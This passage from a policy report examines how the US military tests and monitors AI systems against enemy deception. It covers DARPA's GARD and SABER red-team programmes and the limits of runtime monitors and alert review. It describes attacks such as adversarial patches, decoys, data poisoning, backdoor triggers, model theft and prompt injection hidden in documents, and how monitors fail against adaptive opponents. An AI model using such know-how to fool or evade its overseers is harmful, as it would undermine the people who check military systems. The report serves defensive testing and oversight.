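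Operational testers test whether ordinary soldiers can do their jobs with the drone in realistic conditions. Each service has its own agency for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the offices that buy equipment. A red team plays the enemy, and can work within developmental or operational testing. Its independence depends on who pays it and who reads its report.

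| Job | Question | Who does it | Independent of the system owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research into defences | Can anyone build models that are harder to fool? | DARPA, service laboratories and their contractors | Yes, but with no duty towards any particular system |
| Developmental testing | Does the system meet its specification? | Programme office and supplier | No |
| Operational testing | Can troops use it successfully in realistic conditions? | The services' operational test agencies, under central oversight | Yes |
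| Red teaming | Can a determined opponent make it fail? | Established teams for networks, but none for AI on the battlefield as of March 2025 | Only if someone other than the owner controls the team |

A contract that requires "testing" will normally get the developmental kind. If the supplier also chooses the attacks, it is marking its own work.

### What the operational test office can demand

Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because members doubted that the services would report candidly on weapons they wanted to buy. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense, not to any service.

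Under federal law, a major weapons programme cannot begin operational testing until the director approves the test plan, and it cannot move to full-rate production until he has told the Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. He doesn't run the tests or decide whether to buy the weapon, but he could reject a plan for the launcher-spotting drone that included no decoys. This is probably the strongest power that any independent American official has over testing against deception.

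The director has less control over tests of cheap equipment. A small drone may cost too little to count as a major programme, and unless the director adds it to his oversight list, the army's test agency decides how much enemy deception to include in the tests.

In December 2024 the office issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's testers must follow manuals of this kind, whereas the 2025 guidebook on testing AI is advice. A test planner should still check that the manual is current before citing it, because the office has since shrunk.

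In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. The department said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The department has a point if the office mainly repeated the work of the services' test agencies, but those agencies had done little on attacks against machine learning. The order left the director's legal powers intact, but somebody on his staff has to notice that a test plan with ten decoys, all of the same type, is inadequate. How well the drone is tested depends on how many of the remaining 46 people could notice that.

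### GARD built defences and handed over tools

DARPA announced a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Defences at that time typically protected a model against a particular attack specified in advance. DARPA (2019) wanted new defences that would work against broad categories of attack.

Researchers also needed a fair way to tell whether a defence worked. DARPA criticised the usual evaluations for relying on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. GARD responded with Armory, a virtual testbed. A researcher puts a defended model into a scenario, Armory runs known attacks against it, and the researcher then alters the scenario to see whether the defence still works. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that other researchers had started outside the programme. DARPA (2021)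 says the toolbox covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference (attempts to recover information about the training data).

The army's testers could use these tools to attack a copy of the drone's recogniser on a computer before painting any patterns. They could find the patterns that cause the most errors and discard hundreds of harmless ones. They would still not know how a promising pattern looks from a drone 300 metres up in drizzle.

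IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the research organisation MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies produced the testbed and toolbox, along with a benchmark dataset and training materials. All of it is available to outside researchers, so a small supplier can test its own work, but an enemy can also practise on the same tools.

According to budget documents, GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and pass its work to other parts of the department. In March of that year, Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and that some of the tools had gone to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He called that office a logical partner because its job is to speed up AI adoption across the department.

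Turek was describing his own agency's work. The Chief Digital and AI Office received the tools but does not test the army's drones, and the handover did not require the people who test them to use the tools. DOT&E lists the same testbed and toolbox on its website, so operational testers at least know where to find them.

### The gap that SABER is meant to fill

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), funds attacks instead of defences. It was launched in March 2025 to build a model red team for military AI. The red team will tell developers what it finds, but improving the systems it attacks is outside the programme's scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

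DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explains that researchers had usually given the attacker full access to the model and perfect control of its input image. An enemy in the field has to gain access first, and a printed patch has to work in changing light, from many angles, in bad weather and while the camera is moving. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as a high upper limit on what such attacks can do, and considers how close a real enemy could come an open question.

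So the danger to the drone might be smaller than published research suggests. It might also be larger, because an enemy could combine attacks, for example by jamming the drone's radio link so that no human can correct it and then showing its camera a decoy. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective bidders, said that no earlier work had combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model itself.

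Three months after the operational test office issued its manual, Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel and the programme's manager, said the department lacked adequate tools for attacking AI under operational conditions, tested procedures for using them, a place to practise, and an organisation with proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. This is consistent with the manual, since testers can have instructions to assess a system under attack without having anyone who knows how to attack it. But Bastian was also asking companies to bid for work that would fill these gaps, so he had reason to describe them starkly.

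He also told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model. His presentation marks eight places where an enemy could interfere. For the launcher-spotting drone, an enemy could

- arrange the landscape while the army gathers training images
- tamper with the camera
- corrupt the link between the camera and the database
- break into the database and change the images
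- alter the model
- degrade the live feed to the model
- question the model to learn how it works or what data it was trained on
- show it a patch or a backdoor trigger in flight.

The programme office, the supplier, the network defenders and the flying unit each control only some of these eight places, so a red team needs permission from all four to cover every place.

### How the red team works

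SABER has three technical teams. Contractors on the first develop attacks, and a single contractor combines them into one toolkit. The second, the blue team, supplies the systems that the others attack. The third is a government team that designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. It may include national laboratories, university research centres and government experts. The first and third teams together form the red team, and Bastian's plan also includes military operators.

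DARPA chose the members for their different skills. A company good at printing patches did not need to know how to break into a network, because DARPA would pair it with one that did. Anyone attending the exercises needs a Secret clearance, which excludes many academic specialists from the most realistic part of the work.

The targets are a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain and a rotary-wing drone that flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control. DARPA wants the programme to assess systems that could be in service within one to three years. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The drone will probably have only the cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, which makes deception harder. A canvas decoy of a launcher may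 look right to an ordinary camera, but it has no warm engine, so the enemy may need to add a heater to fool a thermal one.

Both targets use small models that classify what their sensors detect. SABER excludes generative models, so its results will be of little use in assessing a headquarters chatbot. They may also be of limited use for the army's particular drone, because the blue teams are existing DARPA and government research groups. One prospective bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer, and has since completed RACER's final experiment at Fort Irwin, California. A programme office that wants its own drone tested against attacks still has to arrange the test.

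Each target gets a nine-month exercise with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The experiments last about a week each and are planned for Seattle and West Point. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to establish a baseline. Between experiments, it studies the results and builds better attacks.

The solicitation promised the attackers no passwords, no ready-made backdoors and no advance copy of the model. DARPA later said that it would vary how much they know about the model, from everything to almost nothing. Comparing these conditions could be one of the most useful things the programme does. If the red team succeeds only with a full copy of the model, the army should spend its money on keeping the model secret, but secrecy won't protect the drone if the team can succeed without one.

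The red team will vary how stealthy its attacks are, and DARPA will count their effect on the human supervisor's decisions as well as on the machine. Both choices bear on who should notice an attack, because the exercises could show which deceptions a supervisor misses.

### What SABER's score measures

DARPA judges the red team by a single number, the AI red team effectiveness metric:

$$ARTE = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

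$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. Performance means average speed for the ground vehicle and the share of missions completed for the drone. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights $\theta$ add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. A lower $P$, $T$ or $C$ gives a higher score. DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

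Suppose the first attacks slow the vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour, so $P$ is 0.8, while $T$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.4. With equal weights the score is 1.67, and the month-nine target is 2.33. If the red team then cut $T$ and $C$ from a combined 1.0 to 0.49, it would reach the target and the programme would report a 40% improvement, even though the attacks still slowed the vehicle only to 16 kilometres an hour.

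An official deciding whether to field the vehicle needs to know $P$ and not just the combined score, although cheaper and faster attacks also matter because an enemy can use more of them. Bastian's presentation adds to the risk of confusion by calling $1/ARTE$ a proxy for operational security risk. Under the published formula, $1/ARTE$ goes down as the attacks get better, so a lower figure would mean a more vulnerable vehicle.

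### Awards, timing and results

Three SABER contracts are public, though there may be others. BAE Systems received one in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*, an entry in a contracts database, lists its value as up to $3,888,370. Lockheed Martin received another that month, worth up to $4,699,075, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. Together the three contracts come to about $12.6 million.

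DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If February was the programme's first month, the solicitation's schedule puts the ground exercise between June 2026 and February 2027 and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. On that schedule, the red team could have completed up to three of its four ground experiments by the end of November 2026. Kitware's later announcement suggests some work may have started later.

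DARPA had published no results by late 2026. This is weak evidence about how the experiments went, since much of the work is classified and participants need the agency's approval to publish. A programme office with cleared staff should ask DARPA for the baseline results instead of waiting for a public report, because even the first experiment would show how well ordinary tools work against a vehicle in the open.

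### Who inherits the red team

DARPA has set aside the programme's last two months for packaging the toolkit and written procedures for others to use. It named three intended recipients: the operational test office, US Cyber Command, and the Threat Systems Management Office, an army organisation that supplies imitation enemy equipment for tests and training. It said the list was not exhaustive. SIGNAL Media reports that the National Security Agency is a partner. DARPA has not said publicly which of these organisations, if any, will keep the team together.

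Each could take over part of the work. The test office can require a red team in a test plan, but it doesn't run one and has lost half its staff. Cyber Command has skilled attackers, though physical deception with materials such as canvas is far from their usual work. The army's threat office already plays the enemy, so it is the most natural place for people who build decoys and print adversarial patches. The NSA helps certify the department's cyber red teams and could plausibly do the same for AI red teams, which would fit well with the test methods it is developing under the president's memorandum.

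GARD's tools passed to a new owner, but tools are much less useful without people who practise with them, and red teams lose their skill quickly if nobody gives them new systems to attack. The department should decide before January 2028 who will employ the SABER team, who can order it to attack a particular system, and who will pay. The portfolio manager for unmanned systems or the planned Autonomous Warfare Command could pay, but neither should then be able to choose the attacks or hold back the report, because their job is to get drones into service.

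### What the National Academies recommended

A 2023 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended that the service's leaders give one general or senior civilian official the job of championing AI testing, with enough authority to carry it out.

The advice was sensible, because a senior champion can move money between test ranges and argue with a programme manager who wants to skip a test. But the title alone would not make the champion accountable if an adversary deceived an aircraft's AI, and an official who promotes testing may have no authority to stop a programme that fails. It is not publicly clear whether the Air Force gave anyone the job with that accountability and authority. Two years after the study, Bastian reported that the whole department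 still lacked guidelines, procedures and a test ground for AI red teams.

### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose the army gets a red team, which tries to fool the drone 60 times and fails every time. The true success rate of such attacks could still be fairly high.

If each attack has the same chance $p$ of working, and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value that they cannot rule out is

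$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 trials this gives 4.9%. If decoys worked at that rate, an enemy who set out 200 could expect about ten to work, and each of those might draw a missile. To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 failed attacks in a row.

| Attacks tried, all failed | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
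| 299 | 1.0% |

If one attack in 60 works, the upper limit on the success rate rises to nearly 8%, and testers then need about 470 trials in all, with no further successes, to show a rate below 1%.

Most field tests could not reach such totals. To fit 299 trials into one seven-day SABER experiment, the team would need to run about 43 a day, each with its own setup. It could spread the trials over all four experiments, but the attacks, and possibly the model, would have changed from one experiment to the next.

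It is also hard to make the flights independent. If the team flies past the same canvas 15 times on each of four days, the flights on any one day share light, paint and wind. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials in a group and $\rho$ is how strongly results within a group resemble each other. With groups of 15 and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the 60 flights count as about 12 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 5% to about 22%. The army may therefore learn more by moving the canvas and changing the time of day than by flying another 50 identical flights.

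Testers can run thousands of trials cheaply in simulation, and should use them to search for promising attacks. But those trials measure success against a simulated camera and simulated weather, so the army still needs enough real flights to check that the simulated results match the real ones.

### The enemy chooses the attack

Even 299 failed attacks are evidence only about the kinds of attack the team tried, in the proportions it tried them. An enemy can look for kinds the testers left out.

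The red team might divide its 60 trials equally among six kinds of decoy, of which five never work and the sixth fools the drone a quarter of the time. The average success rate is then about 4%, and there is a 6% chance that all ten trials of the sixth kind fail and the testers miss it. In that case, their overall limit of 4.9% would be correct for their mixture of decoys but far too low for an enemy who discovers the sixth kind, uses only that, and succeeds a quarter of the time. For each kind taken separately, ten failures rule out only rates above 26%.

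The test sets no limit on how often an untried kind of decoy could fool the drone. More trials of the familiar kinds don't help, and a team with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring known attacks precisely and looking for new ones. I would put most of the early effort into looking for new attacks, because one success proves that the drone has a weakness, while a long run of failures proves much less. Precise measurement is worth doing later, once the team has found the strongest attack it can and the engineers have tried to fix the weakness it exploits.

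The enemy also has more time. SABER's red team can improve its attacks between experiments, which is better than running a fixed list, but an enemy with a captured drone could work on it for years. When the engineers retrain the model, earlier test results no longer fully apply, because a change that defeats one canvas pattern may make the drone vulnerable to another that used to fail.

A test report should list the kinds of attack the team tried, how many independent trials it ran of each kind, what it knew about the model, which version it attacked, and what it had no time to try. Whoever signs to accept the risk from decoys most needs to know what the team didn't get to. She can also conclude very little from 60 failed attacks if all 60 used the same sheet of canvas.

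## Who must detect deception while the system is in use

The enemy will try decoys that the launcher-spotting drone was never tested against. Once the drone is in service, somebody has to notice if it starts reporting launchers that don't exist or stops reporting ones that do. Four groups could notice: the operators who watch the drone's output, the intelligence staff, the cyber defenders and the engineers who maintain the model. They look at different evidence, and no group's evidence reveals every kind of attack.

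### What four observers can notice

A drone operator can compare the software's output with the video on her screen. If the software marks a launcher in the middle of a lake, or ignores a truck she can plainly see, she knows at once that something is wrong, though not whether an enemy caused it. She will probably miss a decoy good enough to fool a person. If she watches only the marks, she will also miss a launcher that the software has overlooked.

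Operators may check less as they get used to the software. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers called "cognitive surrender". These findings concern language models, so they apply more directly to a headquarters chatbot than to the drone. An analyst who accepts a summary without opening the original documents can't notice that a hidden instruction made the model leave something out.

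The intelligence staff can compare reports from many sources over several weeks. Twelve launchers in one valley look suspicious if nobody has seen a fuel truck, intercepted a radio call or found a tyre track there. The staff need many sources because a serious deception uses several channels. In 2003, American special forces working with Kurdish fighters used false signals and communications to create the illusion of a large attack in northern Iraq, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics*. But the staff will miss an attack too rare to form a pattern, such as a backdoor the enemy uses once, on the morning of an offensive. They also don't normally see the model's files.

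Cyber defenders can see who logged in, which files changed and how much data left the network, so they are the most likely to catch an intruder who copies or replaces the model on an army server. They have no such data to examine when the enemy uses painted canvas to fool the model or tests a captured drone in a workshop, or when someone poisoned the training images at a subcontractor years ago.

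The engineers who maintain the model can collect statistics on its inputs and its confidence scores. A change in these statistics over time, called drift, may mean that the inputs differ from the data the model was trained on. But engineers usually look for drift in averages, and a few decoys barely change an average. Suppose the drone makes 10,000 detections a day with an average confidence of 0.90, and decoys reduce the confidence of ten of them to 0.50. The day's average falls by only 0.0004, and a cloudy morning could easily change it by more. A decoy that the model accepts with full confidence doesn't lower the average at all.

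| Attack | Operator | Intelligence staff | Cyber defender | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy or pattern (evasion) | Catches crude ones | May see a pattern if the enemy repeats it | Misses it | Misses small numbers |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Sees an odd error once the trigger appears | Misses a single use | Misses it if it began at a supplier | Misses it until someone sends the image |
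| Altered model | Sees only obvious errors | Usually misses it | Catches changes on networks they watch | Catches changed files or answers |
| Model theft | Misses it | May learn of it from other sources | Catches copying over the network, but not a captured drone | May notice unusual queries |
| Prompt injection | Misses a fluent omission | Catches it if someone has read the original | Usually misses it | May find it in saved inputs |

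The backdoor is the hardest of these to catch because the first sign may be a single wrong answer in the field, which the operator might dismiss as a glitch. The maintainer could connect the error with a marking on the truck, but only if the operator saved the picture and sent it. Detection therefore depends as much on sharing evidence as on watching carefully.

### Which staff holds counter-deception

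Armies had to detect decoys long before they used machine learning, and their doctrine assigns the task. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020), which Britain has also issued as its own doctrine, requires the chief of the intelligence staff to detect enemy deception and the chief of the operations staff to coordinate the response. The staff who plan NATO's own deceptions may lend their expertise but should not take over counter-deception, because that could confuse and undermine their own work.

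The rules on who must detect deception are clearer than most rules on military AI. An officer in a British headquarters who suspects that the enemy is using decoys knows whose job it is to find out. That job includes detecting decoys aimed at software, though this is less obvious. NATO describes deception as "a psychological process" and devotes an annex to human thinking, but a footnote defines the decision-maker whom a deceiver targets as "a person or artificial intelligence responsible for decision making".

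The footnote describes enemy decision-makers whom NATO might deceive, but NATO also tells commanders to expect adversaries to try to deceive them. The intelligence chief can therefore hardly ignore attacks on allied machines. The drone's recogniser only marks launchers for an analyst and makes no decisions itself, but NATO notes that a deceiver may reach a decision-maker indirectly by influencing "groups or sensors". On a fair reading, the intelligence chief's duty already covers the canvas launcher, whether it is meant to fool the analyst or only the software.

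The intelligence chief has a duty to detect deception, but she may have no access to the model's confidence scores and no engineer to explain them. The US Department of Defense's Tailoring Guide leaves monitoring to the AI and cybersecurity teams, who have the scores. A headquarters has to connect those teams with the intelligence staff, for example by sending the staff the monitor's alerts.

American joint doctrine covers the subject in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), which followed a July 2006 edition. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the older edition tells forces to assume that the enemy is also practising deception and to run defensive and offensive "counterdeception". The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave counterdeception its own chapter, whose heading calls it an element of military deception, but NATO treats the two as separate.

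The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the commander responsible for conducting deception. That responsibility does not settle which of her staff must look for enemy deception, so she should name the officer in her orders. In an allied headquarters, who has this duty may also depend on nationality. The United States entered a reservation to the NATO text, under which American personnel will follow their own joint doctrine if NATO does not align the text with its senior publications.

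The older American texts are also a weak basis for a duty to protect machines. The 2006 edition discusses targets who may not receive a story or may not believe it, which describes a person much better than a recogniser. Both editions predate the Pentagon's first machine learning team, set up in 2017. Anyone drafting a duty from American doctrine should look for a later edition, check whether it treats software as a target, and say so in the order if it doesn't.

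Counter-deception can also conflict with ordinary security practice. An engineer who learns that a canvas pattern fools the drone will want to retrain the model and warn every user, but an intelligence chief may prefer to say nothing. Under NATO doctrine, once the staff have confirmed a deception, the commander encourages the enemy to keep putting effort into it. If the drones suddenly ignore the canvas, the enemy may realise that the trick has failed and invent a better one. A commander could keep flying the same routes while analysts quietly discard the false launchers, but other units with the same drone would still need a warning. NATO leaves the response to the commander and her operations and planning staff, so engineers should consult them before changing the model.

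### Checking the system while it runs

Software can help all four observers by checking a system's inputs and outputs for signs of trouble while it is in use. This is called runtime monitoring, and there are four main ways to do it.

Comparing sensors is probably the drone's most useful check. Suppose a canvas decoy launcher fools the ordinary camera 30% of the time and the thermal camera 20% of the time. If these failures were independent, the decoy would fool both cameras only 6% of the time. But an enemy who builds the decoy to fool both cameras makes the failures coincide, and the figure could rise to 20%. NATO advises deceivers to use many channels and to tell a false story that the target's sensors can confirm, and a competent enemy will presumably do the same.

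Sensors can also disagree when no one is trying to deceive them. A real launcher that has stood all night with a cold engine may look like a decoy on a thermal camera. If the software discards every launcher on which the sensors disagree, the enemy can hide real launchers by letting them cool. The software should therefore refer disagreements to a person for another look instead of settling them automatically.

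Input checks examine the picture or document itself. The software may test whether a picture resembles those the model learned from, or blur the picture slightly and run the model again. Blurring can make a finely tuned pattern lose its effect, but a good canvas copy of a launcher will still look like a launcher. For a chatbot, a filter can search documents for hidden text or for sentences that read like instructions. This works poorly on captured military orders, which consist largely of instructions, so a line telling officers not to mention the second battalion could be either a prompt injection or part of the order.

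Output monitoring looks for unusual results. Suppose the drone normally reports an average of four launchers a day in a certain valley, and an alarm goes off when it reports ten or more. If the reports are independent, so that the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, chance alone will set off the alarm about three times a year. Decoys that add an average of two false reports a day will set it off about one day in twelve, so they could stand there for nearly two weeks before the first alarm. The arrival of ten real launchers would also set it off, so somebody still has to find out what is in the valley.

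The maintainers can also feed the system test cases whose answers they know. If they run the same 200 pictures through the recogniser every morning, an unchanged model should give essentially the same answers each day. A difference could mean that someone has altered the model or that an update has gone wrong. The check is especially useful for a closed model on a supplier's servers, where the army can't inspect the file, although a chatbot's wording can vary even when the model hasn't changed. The check won't find a backdoor that was present from the start unless one of the pictures contains the trigger.

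A supervisor can also test the analysts by adding images of known decoys to the queue they review and counting how many they catch. She must label these images so that software can remove them before any reach a missile crew.

All of these detectors do much worse against an opponent who knows about them and adapts.

### Why the alerts need a staffed reviewer

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the army's drones together make 10,000 detections a day, of which the enemy has manipulated ten. A monitor catches 90% of the manipulated detections and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise nine real alerts and about 100 false ones, for a total of about 109. The chance that any one alert is real is

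$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

The monitor classifies about 99% of detections correctly, but about eleven in twelve of its alerts are false. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the checks take about nine hours a day, or 64 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. If the order's only instruction is that "operators will monitor alerts", the work will fall to people who are already flying a drone. The order needs to name a reviewer who has enough staff to cover every day.

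The army can reduce the workload by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more attacks. The figures below are illustrative and assume the same 10,000 detections and five minutes for each alert.

| Monitor setting | Manipulated detections caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Review time a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 1.3 hours | 38% |
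| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 9 hours | 8% |
| Sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 42 hours | 2% |

Whoever sets how readily the system raises an alarm decides how many manipulated detections get through. A contractor might choose a setting with fewer alarms because it produces fewer complaints, and a unit short of analysts might do the same. The intelligence chief should choose the setting, because that officer is responsible for detecting deception, and the commander should know how many attacks the army expects to miss.

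The reviewer's job gets harder when the enemy attacks only occasionally. If the enemy manipulates ten detections on one day a month, the monitor at its middle setting will raise about 3,000 alerts that month, of which nine are real. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one without checking it properly. These figures are invented, but the proportion of real attacks was also low in the civilian case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, where about one flag in 46 was adversarial.

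It makes sense to start by reviewing the detections that someone is about to act on, because an alert read after a missile has landed can help investigators but not the people it hit. If 100 of the day's 10,000 detections are going to a missile crew, the monitor will wrongly flag only about one of them. A reviewer can check that one before anyone fires and leave the flags on the other detections until later. She needs the original picture, a second source and a direct line to whoever can hold the strike.

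Finding reviewers may be difficult. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Even in 2017, he said, he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but a commander without trained reviewers can't fix the shortage by ordering everyone to be careful.

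### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. CNN published the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Later press accounts repeat CNN's reporting and do not independently confirm it. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions.

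The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI write up the finding as a formal report, which went out across the military.

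All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found that it came from a chatbot and called off the boarding.

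The published accounts describe an error and mention no enemy deception. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, also treated it as a possible error when they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter refers to "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces with no basis in its sources. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran, which would also be an error rather than enemy deception.

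The ship case is therefore poor evidence that anyone has attacked a military language model, but it does suggest how such an attack might go unnoticed. There is no sign that anyone forged the manifest or hid an instruction in a public document that the chatbot read, but if someone had, the analyst would have received an equally confident answer.

Using AI a second time may have made the error harder to see. The finished report was formatted like any other, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out, and commanders treated it as accurate. One sentence from the analyst saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given them a reason to ask who had checked the manifest.

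A person eventually caught the mistake, but it is not publicly known whether this was through a routine check or luck. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the military applied before the report reached the boarding force. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government tool, or what the cargo really was. Its sources said that the military and intelligence agencies had no single set of guidelines for using AI, and that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

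In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the president's own use of chatbots, including the rules for keeping inputs and outputs, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. If the analyst's prompt, the source documents and the chatbot's answer were kept in a case like the ship's, an investigator could check whether the chatbot had invented the cargo or followed a hidden instruction. That check would not catch a forged manifest that the chatbot had read correctly, so somebody would also have to compare the manifest with another source, such as the port's loading records.

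## Who reports, suspends and investigates after a suspected attack

Suppose a missile crew fires at what an army drone has identified as a launcher, and the next day a patrol finds scorched canvas on a wooden frame. The unit now knows that the recognition software was wrong, but not whether the enemy built the frame to fool the software or a human observer, or whether a farmer was using it to cover hay. Someone still has to report the mistake, decide whether the drones fly the next day, preserve the images, find the cause, warn other users and eventually return the drones to normal service.

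### One definition for accidents and attacks

NSPM-11, the president's memorandum of June 2026, defines "AI incident response" to cover degraded performance from ordinary malfunctions as well as from adversarial attacks. The unit can therefore open a case because the drone failed, without first finding evidence of an attack, which might be lost if rain washes the paint off the canvas.

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, took the same approach in slides for a NIST workshop, using the term "AI incident" for backdoors and data poisoning as well as user error and gradual changes in data. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) instead sorted incidents by AI's role, such as the target of an attack or a tool the attacker uses to deceive people. Those categories help an investigator who already knows what happened,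 but not the unit with the canvas, which doesn't know.

But NSPM-11's definition doesn't give anyone the job. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*). Armed forces have several such doctrines, for network intrusions, faulty equipment and mistaken strikes, and the canvas launcher could fall under any of them.

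### Raising the alarm

An operator can always tell her commander. From there, a suspected decoy goes to the intelligence staff, a suspected intrusion to the cyber defenders and a suspected fault to the programme office. Suppliers must report critical or actively exploited software vulnerabilities under the Chief Information Officer's September instruction. No public American rule appears to name one office to receive every report of a fooled recogniser, whatever the cause.

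Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May print of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Secretary of Defense set up a department-wide programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Secretary would choose "an appropriate official" to receive the reports, look for recurring failures and send out alerts.

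An event would count as an incident if an AI system

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degraded a mission's performance or reliability, in real use or in realistic conditions
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

None of these depends on the cause. A missile wasted on a canvas decoy fits the first, and the chatbot report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship fits the last. The programme would also cover weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, so a red team could report a paint pattern that the recogniser couldn't handle.

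The print is less exact about reporting. It would make the Secretary "require prompt reporting", but it doesn't specify who must report or set a deadline in hours. A separate, protected channel would let service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" report in good faith. The company that labelled the drone's training images could use it to admit that some labels were wrong, and the department could not punish the company "on the basis of that report alone". This should bring in reports that people would otherwise withhold. But a company that had also broken its contract could still lose the contract for the breach, so some will probably stay quiet.

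The official would sort each case by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. From 2027 to 2031 the Secretary would send Congress unclassified yearly totals. Under the print, these totals would be grouped by level of response, not by cause, so Congress might learn how many incidents were serious but not how many were attacks.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the programme was still in the bill when the House passed it in July. Earlier that month, senators had failed to open debate on their own version. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* lists plans for deploying AI agents among the Senate committee's technology provisions, but no incident programme, so the House may have had to bargain for it. On 3 December, Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers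 Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026) reported that Senate leaders might attach the defence bill to a spending package. Congress had not released the text, and Section 1501 was still a proposal.

### How the cause can change who gets the report
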